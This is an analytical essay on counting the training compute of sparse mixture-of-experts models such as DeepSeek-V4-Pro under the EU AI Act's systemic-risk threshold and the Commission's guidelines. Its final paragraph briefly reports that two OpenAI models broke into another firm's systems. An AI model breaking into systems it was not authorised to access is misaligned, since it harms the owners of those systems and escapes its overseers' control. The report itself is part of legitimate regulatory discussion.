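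Three models are too few to generalise from, but they show the danger of assuming a typical MFU. Erben and colleagues put typical MFU between 20% and 60%. A guess of 40% would be close for V3, but for Beam it would give 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the architecture-based count and over the EU threshold. Expecting accuracy within a factor of two therefore seems optimistic when the utilisation has to be guessed. For MoE models whose developers measured utilisation, the two counts agree closely mostly because the developers used the active-parameter count to calculate the MFU.

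A rough check can still catch a mistake as large as using V3's total parameters, but it can't settle a close case such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the 6ND formula puts 3% below the threshold. With an uncertainty of a factor of two either way, the model's training compute could be anywhere from 4.9 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25.

### What an outsider can check

If a model's weights are open, an outsider can recalculate its active parameters and attention comparisons from the configuration, as earlier sections did for V3. They can also run training steps on similar chips and measure the speed. NVIDIA came close to doing this when it benchmarked V3 on H100s. Its measured speed was 4% below DeepSeek's figure, or 15% below if NVIDIA counted the whole attention grid. An outsider can use such a test to judge whether a claimed speed is believable and, given the number of training tokens, to estimate the chip-hours.

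The weights don't reveal how many tokens the model trained on, however, or how long the run took. For those, a checker depends on the developer. The most useful records are:

- the number of tokens processed in each stage, including repeats;
- the number of chips in use over time, with stoppages and repeated steps marked;
- the average speed in tokens per second, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of N;
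- the number format of the main multiplications, and the peak speed behind any utilisation figure;
- the amount of recomputation, padding and dropped tokens.

Separate figures for each stage also help, because utilisation varies between stages. DeepSeek reports another 119,000 chip-hours for extending V3 to longer texts. The roughly 10^23 FLOP calculated earlier for the two extension phases implies a utilisation of about 25% of the 16-bit peak, compared with 39% for the main run when attention is included.

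Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud providers for evidence, since their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying those chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute, but the records can't show how much of the time went into one model. They are also less useful when the developer owns the data centre. A checker can also look at energy use. Meta's card lists a peak power of 700 watts per chip, so 370,000 chip-hours should have used no more than about 260 megawatt-hours in the chips themselves. Much higher energy use would suggest unreported hours. Energy use only confirms the hours, so the checker still needs the utilisation to estimate the compute.

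Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems too loose for MoE models. It would catch a developer who mixed up V3's two parameter counts, but not one who did the same with Mixtral's, which differ by a factor of 3.6. The Commission's own example would narrowly pass. No such comparison would catch a developer who invented a consistent set of figures, as Erben and colleagues concede. They say direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

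## What the rules and official guidance say about sparse models

Even with complete records, a developer can reach several defensible totals for one training run, depending on what the count includes. The EU's AI Act is binding but contains almost nothing on how to count compute. The European Commission provides a method in its guidelines, which are not binding, but it will follow them when enforcing the Act.

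### The AI Act counts operations

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act sets the systemic-risk threshold by presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The quotations come from the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, an April 2025 working paper from its AI Office that reproduces the relevant passages.

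The word "used" in Article 51(2) favours counting only active parameters, because an expert that the router passes over performs no computation for that token. The article doesn't mention parameters, and anyone who wants to multiply by the total parameter count has to explain why operations that no chip carried out should count under the law.

Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". In programming, an assignment stores a value, so a very literal reader could count every number that a chip copies when it sends a token to an expert or reads an entry from a lookup table. Neither of the Commission's two methods counts this copying, and chip makers' peak speeds don't include it either.

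Parameters do appear in other parts of the Act, always without the word "total" or "active":

- Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose.
- Annex XI includes the number of parameters in the technical documentation that developers must keep.
- Annex XIII includes it among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the compute threshold.

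It is unclear whether a model with 5 billion total parameters and 800 million active ones meets the recital's figure of one billion parameters. The Commission has mostly avoided the problem by converting that figure into a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a dense model of that size on a lot of data.

A model's total parameter count could matter legally under Annex XIII. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the guidelines that it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. Nothing in the annex prevents officials from considering all 671 billion of V3's parameters when they make that judgement. They would be using the total to measure the model's size, not to count training operations.

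The documentation form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers has an entry for the total number of parameters. An official who multiplied that number by six and by the number of training tokens would overstate V3's training compute by a factor of 18. Anyone using the form to check a compute estimate also needs the number of active parameters.

### What changed between April and July 2025

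The AI Office published its consultation paper on 22 April 2025 and took comments for a month. The paper stated that it did not prejudge the final decision. The European Commission published the final text on 18 July as *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Both versions write the 6ND formula as 6PD, where P is the number of parameters, but they differ on almost everything that matters for a sparse model.

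| | April consultation paper | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Models that 6PD covers | large transformer models | "some dense" large language models |
| Meaning of P | parameters active per forward pass | total parameters |
| Mixture-of-experts | an example of combining smaller models | not mentioned in the annex on compute |
| Accepted error | approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% overall |
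| Threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The final version omits the word "active" from the definition of P. It also omits a footnote to the passage explaining that training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training examples. In that footnote, the AI Office had specified the parameters "active in each forward pass".

The Commission most likely took sparse models out of the formula and then didn't write a replacement for them, rather than changing its mind about MoE models. The new definition of P could suggest otherwise, because P now means total parameters, while a developer in April would have used V3's 37 billion active parameters. But the Commission also narrowed the formula to dense models, whose total and active counts are the same, so "total" is accurate for every model the formula now covers.

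The higher threshold makes this omission more serious. Both parameter counts put the fifty-layer toy model from the first section above the April paper's threshold of 10^22, so its developer wouldn't have needed to know which count was right. The July threshold of 10^23 falls between the two results, so the choice of count decides whether the model exceeds it. The Commission raised the threshold because some of the models behind the lower figure were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

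In April, the AI Office wanted developers who estimate compute from their hardware to average the peak speeds of their chips by chip type and number format. The final guidelines mention only chip type. A developer that trains in a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit formats, as DeepSeek did, therefore has to decide which peak speed to use, and the wrong choice can double the compute estimate.

### The rule that now applies to sparse models

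With 6PD reserved for dense models, an MoE developer who estimates from the architecture has to use the more general rule in paragraph 131 of the guidelines. The European Commission gives it for any neural network trained by forward and backward passes:

training compute = number of passes × operations performed in a full pass

A full pass is one forward pass plus its backward pass. If each pass for V3 processes one sequence of 4,096 tokens, at 250 billion operations per token including attention comparisons, it takes about 1.0 × 10^15 operations. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 billion passes, for a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is the same if a pass covers a single token or a whole batch, as long as the operations per pass and the number of passes use the same definition.

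This rule gives the active count without using the term, because the experts that a token skips perform no operations for it. It is also more robust than the definition that the Commission dropped, because an expert adds operations only for the tokens it receives, even when chips process many tokens in one batch. Under the dropped definition, someone could argue that all 671 billion of V3's parameters are "active per forward pass" if the pass covers a batch, since practically every expert receives some of the 63 million tokens in each of V3's batches.

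The final text supports the right result for MoE models, but a developer has to derive it from a general principle. A sentence stating that P means active parameters in a sparse model would have been much easier to apply.

The guidelines leave some smaller questions open, including whether to count the optimizer's compute. Under paragraph 119, developers should account for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any "directly contributing to parameter updates". Read literally, that includes the optimizer, but the rule of multiplying passes by operations leaves it out. The difference matters only if the optimizer is as compute-heavy as Muon and the model is close to a threshold, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro is.

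It is also unclear whether developers must count padding. Padding fits the words "operations performed" but not the test in paragraph 119, because it does not contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission's list of compute that developers need not count includes activation recomputation but not padding. The list contains only examples and may change, so a developer could reasonably exclude padding too and say so.

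The guidelines say developers "need not" count recomputation, so developers may include it or leave it out. Two developers with identical runs could therefore follow the guidelines and report totals up to a third apart. Developers who use chip-hours face the same choice, because the guidelines ask for "GPU utilisation" without specifying whether it includes recomputation. A published figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports what it counted.

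### Text written by other models

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and this is the definition that applies to the 10^23 threshold. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, developers must compare the cumulative amount of compute with the 10^25 threshold. Recital 111 extends that amount to activities such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

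The choice of parameter count also affects how much compute is counted for synthetic data. A developer that trains on model-written text that isn't publicly accessible must include the forward passes that produced the text, even for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts all 100.

Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens of such text, uses a model like V3 to write it and keeps a tenth of the output. The model has to write 10 trillion tokens. Generating text needs no backward pass, so each token takes two operations per active parameter:

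2 × (37 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

With total parameters, the result would be 1.3 × 10^25, and the data alone would push the new model over the systemic-risk threshold.

A developer that buys access to another company's model may not know the model's active parameter count or how many samples the company's software discarded. In April, the AI Office proposed to accept reasonable estimates in such cases if the developer documented its method. The final guidelines include a general duty to document assumptions and uncertainties, which should have the same effect.

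### Mixture-of-experts models built from existing checkpoints

Developers can build an MoE model from an existing model instead of training it from scratch. In upcycling, they start from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), copy its feed-forward block several times to make the experts, and add a new router in front of them. Further training then makes the copies diverge. Developers can also train several copies of a dense model on different subjects and then combine them as experts.

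The April paper covered such models in a confusing sentence. It required developers who combine smaller models into a new one, "for example via the Mixture-of-Experts technique", to include the compute used to train those smaller models. In most MoE models, however, the experts are trained together from the first step. A reader new to the subject could easily have concluded that each expert was once a separate model whose training compute had to be added.

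Paragraph 121 of the final guidelines no longer mentions MoE. It instead applies whenever a developer merges or averages weights, or uses existing weights to initialise a model. The compute used to produce those weights then counts towards the new model's cumulative total. This rule adds nothing to the total for an ordinary MoE model, but for an upcycled one it adds the compute used to produce the checkpoint.

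Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 56 billion of them in feed-forward blocks, on 15 trillion tokens. The developer then makes eight experts from each feed-forward block, with two in use per token, and trains the result on another 6 trillion tokens. Ignoring the router, the new model has 14 + 8 × 56 = 462 billion total parameters and 14 + 2 × 56 = 126 billion active ones.

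| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense checkpoint | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Training as an MoE model | 6 × (126 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Cumulative total | | 1.08 × 10^25 |

Neither stage reaches 10^25, but the total does. A developer that reported only the MoE stage would leave out more than half the compute.

The checkpoint should count once, even though the new model contains eight copies of its feed-forward blocks. Paragraph 121 refers to the compute used to train the weights, and copying them takes no training. Counting the checkpoint eight times would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer first trained each of the eight copies on its own 500 billion tokens, those eight runs would add 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the shared starting checkpoint would still count once.

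It is less clear whether inherited compute counts towards the 10^23 threshold, because paragraph 121 concerns cumulative compute and this threshold uses the narrower definition. The compute could count because the checkpoint's training updated parameters that are now in the model, or it could be excluded because they were a different model's parameters at the time. The annex doesn't settle the point, but the argument for counting it seems stronger, since otherwise a developer could keep almost any model under 10^23 by saving it and restarting.

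The guidelines treat distillation differently. A developer who trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, often called the teacher, need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Copying the 70-billion-parameter model's weights into experts therefore adds 6.3 × 10^24 to the total, while training on that model's outputs adds only the compute used to generate them.

Upcycling another company's model can also make a company legally responsible for the result. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, the Act's term for the party with the legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If another company upcycled the dense model above and trained it on only 1 trillion more tokens, counting active parameters would give 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12% of the original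 compute, and the company would have no provider duties. Counting total parameters would give 44%, and the company would have them.

### The 5% and 30% tolerances

The April and July tolerances apply to different things. In April, the AI Office proposed to presume an approximation valid if it changed the final result by less than 5%. For V3, leaving out the routers (0.3%) or the multi-token-prediction module (about 4%) would have met this test. Leaving out attention comparisons would not, because they make up more than a tenth of the total. In the April paper, the AI Office didn't address how to treat several approximations of 4% each, all in the same direction.

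The July margin covers the whole estimate. Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for instance before training ends. This difficulty arises with models whose number of active parameters varies from token to token, since their developers can't know the average in advance.

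The 30% is a share of the reported figure, so a report of 1.0 × 10^25 allows for a true value between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. The lowest acceptable report is therefore 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, of the true value. This margin is large for a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The margin doesn't raise the legal threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, because Article 51(2) refers to the computation used, and the Commission can't change that in non-binding guidelines. "Best judgement" also doesn't protect a developer that knows its estimate is too low, since a better figure from its own logs would be its best judgement.

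The 30% margin is also too small to cover confusing total parameters with active ones. An estimate from total parameters falls within the margin only if at least 70% of the parameters are active. About 28% are active in Mixtral 8x7B, and under 6% in DeepSeek-V3.

### Advice from researchers and industry

Erben and colleagues' instruction to count only activated experts is still the clearest statement on sparse models in any document with an EU logo. Their study has no legal force, and its editors at the Joint Research Centre say its recommendations aren't their own position, but it shows what advice the Commission had. The same pool of experts also commented on the guidelines during the consultation, so the idea of counting only active parameters was not obscure when the final text left it out.

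Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation because, they argue, it is simple, works for any training technique and lets developers keep their designs secret. They also want developers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. The guidelines require only one estimate and let the developer choose the method.

The study recommends measuring chip-hours on the condition that the definition of compute doesn't exclude particular techniques, because a chip's utilisation log doesn't separate one kind of work from another. The Commission's guidelines exclude several, including recomputation and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during fine-tuning. A developer that measures chip-hours has to subtract these from its total or accept a higher figure. For an MoE model with much recomputation, the architecture-based approach is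 therefore easier to reconcile with the guidelines, despite the study's advice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a brief on measuring training compute. The brief has no official standing, and the Forum's members are among the companies subject to compute thresholds. It allows developers to ignore routers if the effect is within 5%. That is reasonable for large models, whose routers take well under 5% of the arithmetic, but the allowance wouldn't cover small research models with very many experts.

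### Laws outside the EU

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing model. The total for an upcycled MoE model would therefore include the compute used to train its checkpoint, much as in the EU. Counting integer operations adds some work, such as calculating the addresses of entries in a lookup table, but in a language model this is tiny next to the matrix multiplications.

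New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10^26. Neither state's law contains a formula, a definition of active parameters or a margin of error. South Korea's AI Basic Act refers to cumulative training compute and leaves the number to a decree, which also sets it at 10^26.

All of these laws count operations that training used or performed, so the argument for the active count is the same as under Article 51(2). The EU guidelines are more detailed than the two state laws, but a developer of a sparse model still has to infer which count to use.

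### Enforcement and the threshold review

The EU duties began in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026, so a wrong count had few consequences in the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

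On its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission still describes the guidelines as a legally non-binding guide to how it will enforce the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer that counts active parameters and explains why should be in a strong position before either the Commission or the Court. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

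A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes it has. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

Training compute is harder to check for open-source models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, need not keep technical documentation for the authorities unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at just under 10^25 FLOP may therefore be exempt from keeping the records that would show whether the estimate was right. The compute can't be calculated from the public configuration alone, because it doesn't give the number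 of training tokens.

Employees may be a better source for that. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. Erben and colleagues had recommended such protected channels for checking compute figures.

Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, because they expect 10^25 to cover too many models for the regulator to evaluate properly.

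In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, summarizing an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. He wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months.

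EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems but no new compute threshold. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no sign of a change to the 10^25 figure or the July 2025 guidelines.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make the choice of parameter count irrelevant for some models but not others. V3 would be below it even with total parameters, which give 6.0 × 10^25. V4-Pro would be below it with active parameters (9.7 × 10^24) but above it with total parameters (3.2 × 10^26).

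A formal technical standard could settle the counting method, but as of October 2026 the European Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service. Revising the guidelines would be quicker, because the Commission can amend them without new legislation, and it has promised to do so when experience or technology requires it. It could restore the April definition of P for sparse models, with "per token" in place of "per forward pass", in one sentence.

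## Whether sparse models let developers report low figures

The rules leave developers to infer how to count a sparse model's compute, so it is natural to suspect that some will choose whichever method gives the smallest total. But the complaint that sparse models let developers report low figures can mean three things:

- the reported figure is below the number of operations the chips performed;
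- the figure is as low as the rules allow, and a fuller count would be higher;
- the figure is correct, but the model is more capable than its compute suggests.

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. He was talking about capability, and a developer that does this has not misreported anything. The next section deals with that complaint. Whether developers can undercount, and how low a figure the rules allow, depends on arithmetic and the wording of the rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good test of both because its training compute is so close to the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

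### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the charge against sparse models runs like this:

1. Compute rules rely on parameter counts.
2. A sparse model has a second, much smaller parameter count.
3. Developers will therefore report less compute than they used.

The first premise is mostly wrong because the thresholds are set in operations. Parameter counts matter only in a shortcut that the EU guidelines offer for some dense models.

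The second premise is true, and the gap can be enormous. *DeepSeek-V4*, the technical report, confirms 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active ones and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro. The 6ND formula gives:

- 6 × (1.6 × 10^12) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP with total parameters;
- 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the larger figure counts operations that no chip performed. In each layer of V4-Pro, a given token uses only 6 of the 384 routed experts. A developer that reports 9.7 × 10^24 operations therefore isn't hiding the 3.1 × 10^26 that this figure leaves out. V3's training used too few chip-hours for its total-parameter figure to be possible.

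A more modest version of the argument is still correct. Developers of sparse models have to decide what "active" means, which operations to add to the formula's result and how much of the 30% tolerance to rely on, and each decision can lower the reported figure.

Most of these decisions also arise with dense models, but sparsity makes some of them matter more. Using only a few experts per token shrinks the main term of the calculation but leaves some of the terms omitted from the short formula as large as before. Attention comparisons, for example, add somewhere between 2% and 15% to V4-Pro's active-parameter figure, as calculated below, but would add less than 0.5% to the figure for a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters and the same attention design. The short formula is therefore less accurate for V4-Pro than for a dense model of that size, even with the right N.

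### Which parameters are in the 49 billion

V4-Pro's configuration is enough to determine whether the published count of 49 billion parameters includes the input embedding, which should be left out of N. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each expert has three 7,168-by-3,072 matrices, for a total of 66.1 million parameters. Every token uses six routed experts and one shared expert in each layer.

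| Part | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|
| Experts (61 layers × 7 × 66.1 million) | 28.21 |
| Attention, including its compression and selection matrices | 19.46 |
| Output layer | 0.93 |
| Routers and the matrices that mix the residual streams | 0.25 |
| Sum | 48.85 |

The sum for V4-Pro is 48.85 billion without the input embedding, which rounds to 49 billion. With the embedding it would be 49.8 billion, which rounds to 50 billion. The same calculation for the smaller V4-Flash gives 13.3 billion without the embedding and 13.8 billion with it, and DeepSeek publishes 13 billion. Both published figures therefore appear to exclude the input embedding, so nothing needs to be subtracted from V4-Pro's. Using the unrounded 48.85 billion, V4-Pro's training compute is 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP.

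Rounding alone can't bring the estimate up to 10^25 either. Even if the true values were 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9.95 × 10^24.

Other definitions of "active" would lower the figure much further. Counting only the experts gives 28.2 billion parameters and 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying the total parameter count by the share of routed experts in use, 6 of 384, gives 25 billion parameters and about 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither definition is reasonable, because every token also goes through attention, which holds 40% of the active parameters.

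Mistakes can have a similar effect. *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* (2026), a third-party guide to the model, reports that some early articles gave V4-Pro about 35 billion active parameters. Anyone who used that figure would have calculated 6.9 × 10^24 and concluded that the model was well below the threshold.

The clearest ambiguity involves a newer model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists the model's activated parameters as "8B/16B" in a table comparing base models. The larger number is the correct one for calculating the compute of the main training run, but a developer could enter either on a form with one box for active parameters and cite its own published table. The table also gives "backbone" parameters instead of a total, a figure that omits the 196 billion parameters in the model's lookup tables. A regulator that asks for "the number of parameters" can therefore get several truthful answers.

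### What the V4-Pro run performed

The guidelines' general rule for architecture-based estimates covers all the operations in a forward and backward pass, so a count based only on active parameters is incomplete. Adding the other operations shows how far 9.7 × 10^24 is from a full count.

V4-Pro has a multi-token-prediction module with the same configuration as V3's. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a reference page on the model, lists this module as a layer in addition to the other 61. The module has about 0.87 billion active parameters of its own, and it also uses the output layer, which adds another 0.93 billion to the count. At six operations per parameter, the total is about 10.8 billion operations per token.

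DeepSeek gave the module's prediction error a weight of 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 towards the end. The weight never fell to zero, so the module ran throughout. The guidelines let developers leave out the training of auxiliary models, but a developer would have only a weak argument for calling this module one. The Commission's examples of auxiliary models are models that score answers. This module's error also changes the main model's parameters, and compute that contributes directly to parameter updates has to be included.

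Adding the module alone brings the total to 1.003 × 10^25. The rounding of the token count then matters, because 32.8 trillion tokens would put the model just below the threshold and 33 trillion puts it just above.

The earlier minimum of 2%, which counts only attention to the latest 128 tokens, is about 6 billion operations per token. The true figure must be higher, by an amount that depends on the length of the sequences and documents.

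*DeepSeek-V4* suggests that long sequences were common. For V4-Flash, DeepSeek used full attention for the first trillion tokens, introduced selection when sequences reached 64,000 tokens and kept it for the rest of the 32 trillion. V4-Pro used full attention for longer, but DeepSeek doesn't say how much longer. If documents had filled 64,000-token sequences throughout, the comparisons would have taken about 45 billion operations per token. That is probably too high for most of the run, because shorter documents packed into one sequence don't attend to each other. The last stage used million-token sequences, where attention takes far more operations per token.

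V4-Pro's batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, 50% larger than V3's. At that size, the Muon optimizer uses about 2.5 billion operations per token, or 0.8% of the training compute calculated from active parameters. For a dense model with 49 billion parameters and the same batch size, the share would be about 0.03%, because Muon's work grows with the total number of parameters.

| Item | Operations per token (billions) | Over 33 trillion tokens (10^24 FLOP) |
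|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 293 | 9.67 |
| Prediction module | 11 | 0.36 |
| Attention comparisons | 6 to 45 | 0.20 to 1.49 |
| Muon | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 313 to 351 | 10.3 to 11.6 |

Even the lower sum is above 10^25. It would remain above if the token count were 32.5 trillion, though only just if Muon were also left out. V4-Pro therefore probably crossed the threshold during pre-training, but the margin at the low end is only about 3% and depends on an interpretation of the configuration.

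The configuration file lists one number per layer, which sets how strongly attention merges older text, and the last number is zero. *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* takes this to mean that the final layer attends to the whole text without merging. One such layer could add as many as 26 billion operations per token at a length of 64,000. But in V4-Flash's list, the zeros at the start belong to layers that, according to DeepSeek, attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The final zero more likely describes the prediction module, whose attention would then take very little compute. The table assumes this.

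The table omits two smaller items. When the error jumped, DeepSeek went back to an earlier state of the model and temporarily chose the experts in advance, which took an additional forward pass over the data. That pass increases the arithmetic in the affected steps by up to a third, but DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible. DeepSeek also recomputed some intermediate results to save memory, but developers don't have to count this recomputation.

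### Post-training

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of the model for fields such as mathematics and coding. It fine-tuned each on examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the final model generates text, the specialists compute the probability of each token, and the final model learns to match those probabilities.

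It is unclear how much compute DeepSeek V4's post-training took. *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* puts post-training for the earlier V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training and assumes a comparable scale for V4. A tenth of V4-Pro's pre-training compute would be about 10^24 FLOP. This is only a rough guide, because post-training's share of cost can differ from its share of compute. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, and chips usually reach lower utilisation during generation than during training.

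Under the guidelines, much of this compute may not have to be counted. The European Commission's exemption for distillation applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and V4-Pro's specialists are parents in this sense. DeepSeek could therefore leave their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning out of the total, even though the final model got many of its skills from them. If DeepSeek had applied the same reinforcement learning directly to the final model, that compute would have counted.

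The guidelines also contain an argument for including it. They treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. But an explicit exemption usually prevails over a general rule, so a developer could reasonably rely on it. The exemption probably offers the largest lawful reduction available to a developer in DeepSeek's position, and it applies whether or not the model is sparse.

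The distillation step itself should count. The final model generates each token (two operations per active parameter), a specialist processes it (two more) and the final model trains on it (six). At ten operations per active parameter per token, about 670 billion tokens of distillation would take V4-Pro from 9.67 × 10^24 operations to the threshold, even without the items in the table.

### What the 30% tolerance adds

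Suppose a developer reported 9.7 × 10^24 for a model like V4-Pro. With the 30% tolerance, the estimate would be acceptable if the true value were as high as

1.3 × (9.7 × 10^24) ≈ 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP

The whole range in the table, from 1.03 to 1.16 × 10^25, fits within the accepted margin of error. A developer could therefore use the short formula and report a figure below the threshold for a model that had passed it, while staying within the margin. If post-training added 10% to the upper end of the range, the true value would be about 1.28 × 10^25 and the report would fall just outside the margin.

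The tolerance doesn't raise the legal threshold or protect a developer that knows its figure is too low. But a developer that never calculated the figures in the other rows of the table could honestly report the one in the first row.

DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 gives the total and active parameters of both models but no token count or compute figure. No compute estimate from the company or notification to the Commission appears to be public. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek released a policy on managing systemic risk. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers. A company could write such a policy because it has a model above the threshold, because it expects to have one, or for reasons unrelated to EU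 law.

A result 3% below the threshold is not evidence that anyone aimed for it. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, from a collection of more than 32 trillion. The amount of available data seems to have determined the token count, which together with the size of the model determined the compute.

### What would reveal a low figure

Each way of lowering a figure leaves traces, but in different records. The percentages are for V4-Pro except where the table names another model.

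| Choice | Effect on the figure | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the experts as active | −42% | Configuration file |
| Applying the share of experts in use to the total | −49% | Configuration file |
| Using the smaller of two active counts (V4.1-Flash) | −50% | Configuration file and a description of what runs in training |
| Leaving out the prediction module | about −3% | Configuration file and training settings |
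| Leaving out attention comparisons | −2% to −13% | Tokens at each sequence length, and document lengths |
| Leaving out repeated data or a training stage | in proportion to the tokens | Token counts for each stage, or chip-hours if the omission is large |
| Leaving out the specialists' training | unknown | Statement of method, with token counts for each stage |
| Reporting the bottom of the tolerance | up to −23% | Statement of method and the developer's own logs |

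For an open model like V4-Pro, anyone can check the rows that depend on the configuration file. For example, the prediction module appears there as a setting that gives the number of extra prediction layers as 1. The rows that can be checked this way also have the biggest reductions, so a developer that publishes its weights is unlikely to make those reductions undetected.

Chip-hours would reveal only the largest errors. At the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 7 million H800 chip-hours, and the total-parameter figure would take about 229 million. The lower sum for V4-Pro's whole pre-training run would take 7.4 million, too close to 7 million to distinguish the two.

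For a closed model, the public has none of these records, but the AI Office can use its enforcement powers to obtain most of them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The office could ask for the configuration, the token counts for each stage and the chip-hours, all of which a developer should have on file. It could also ask for the assumptions that the guidelines expect developers to document.

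Testing a closed model is much less useful for this purpose, because its answers show what it can do but almost nothing about how many tokens its developer trained it on.

One weakness of the statement of method is that providers only have to send it to the Commission if their compute estimate reaches the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider made it, including any approximations. A provider whose figure comes out at 9.7 × 10^24 sends nothing, so the Commission doesn't automatically receive the description that would show the estimate left out the prediction module. The guidelines make such providers responsible for monitoring their own compute closely during and after training.

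The AI Office's requests may have the same gap. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. If the AI Office relied on providers' own classifications to decide whom to ask, a provider that reported a low figure would also have avoided those questions. A simple remedy would be to ask every provider that reports more than, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP to disclose its active parameters, its tokens per training stage and what it left out of its count.

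Regulators also depend on companies to inform them promptly. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another firm's systems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that some of the training-data summaries every provider must publish were still missing, including for some of the newest models.

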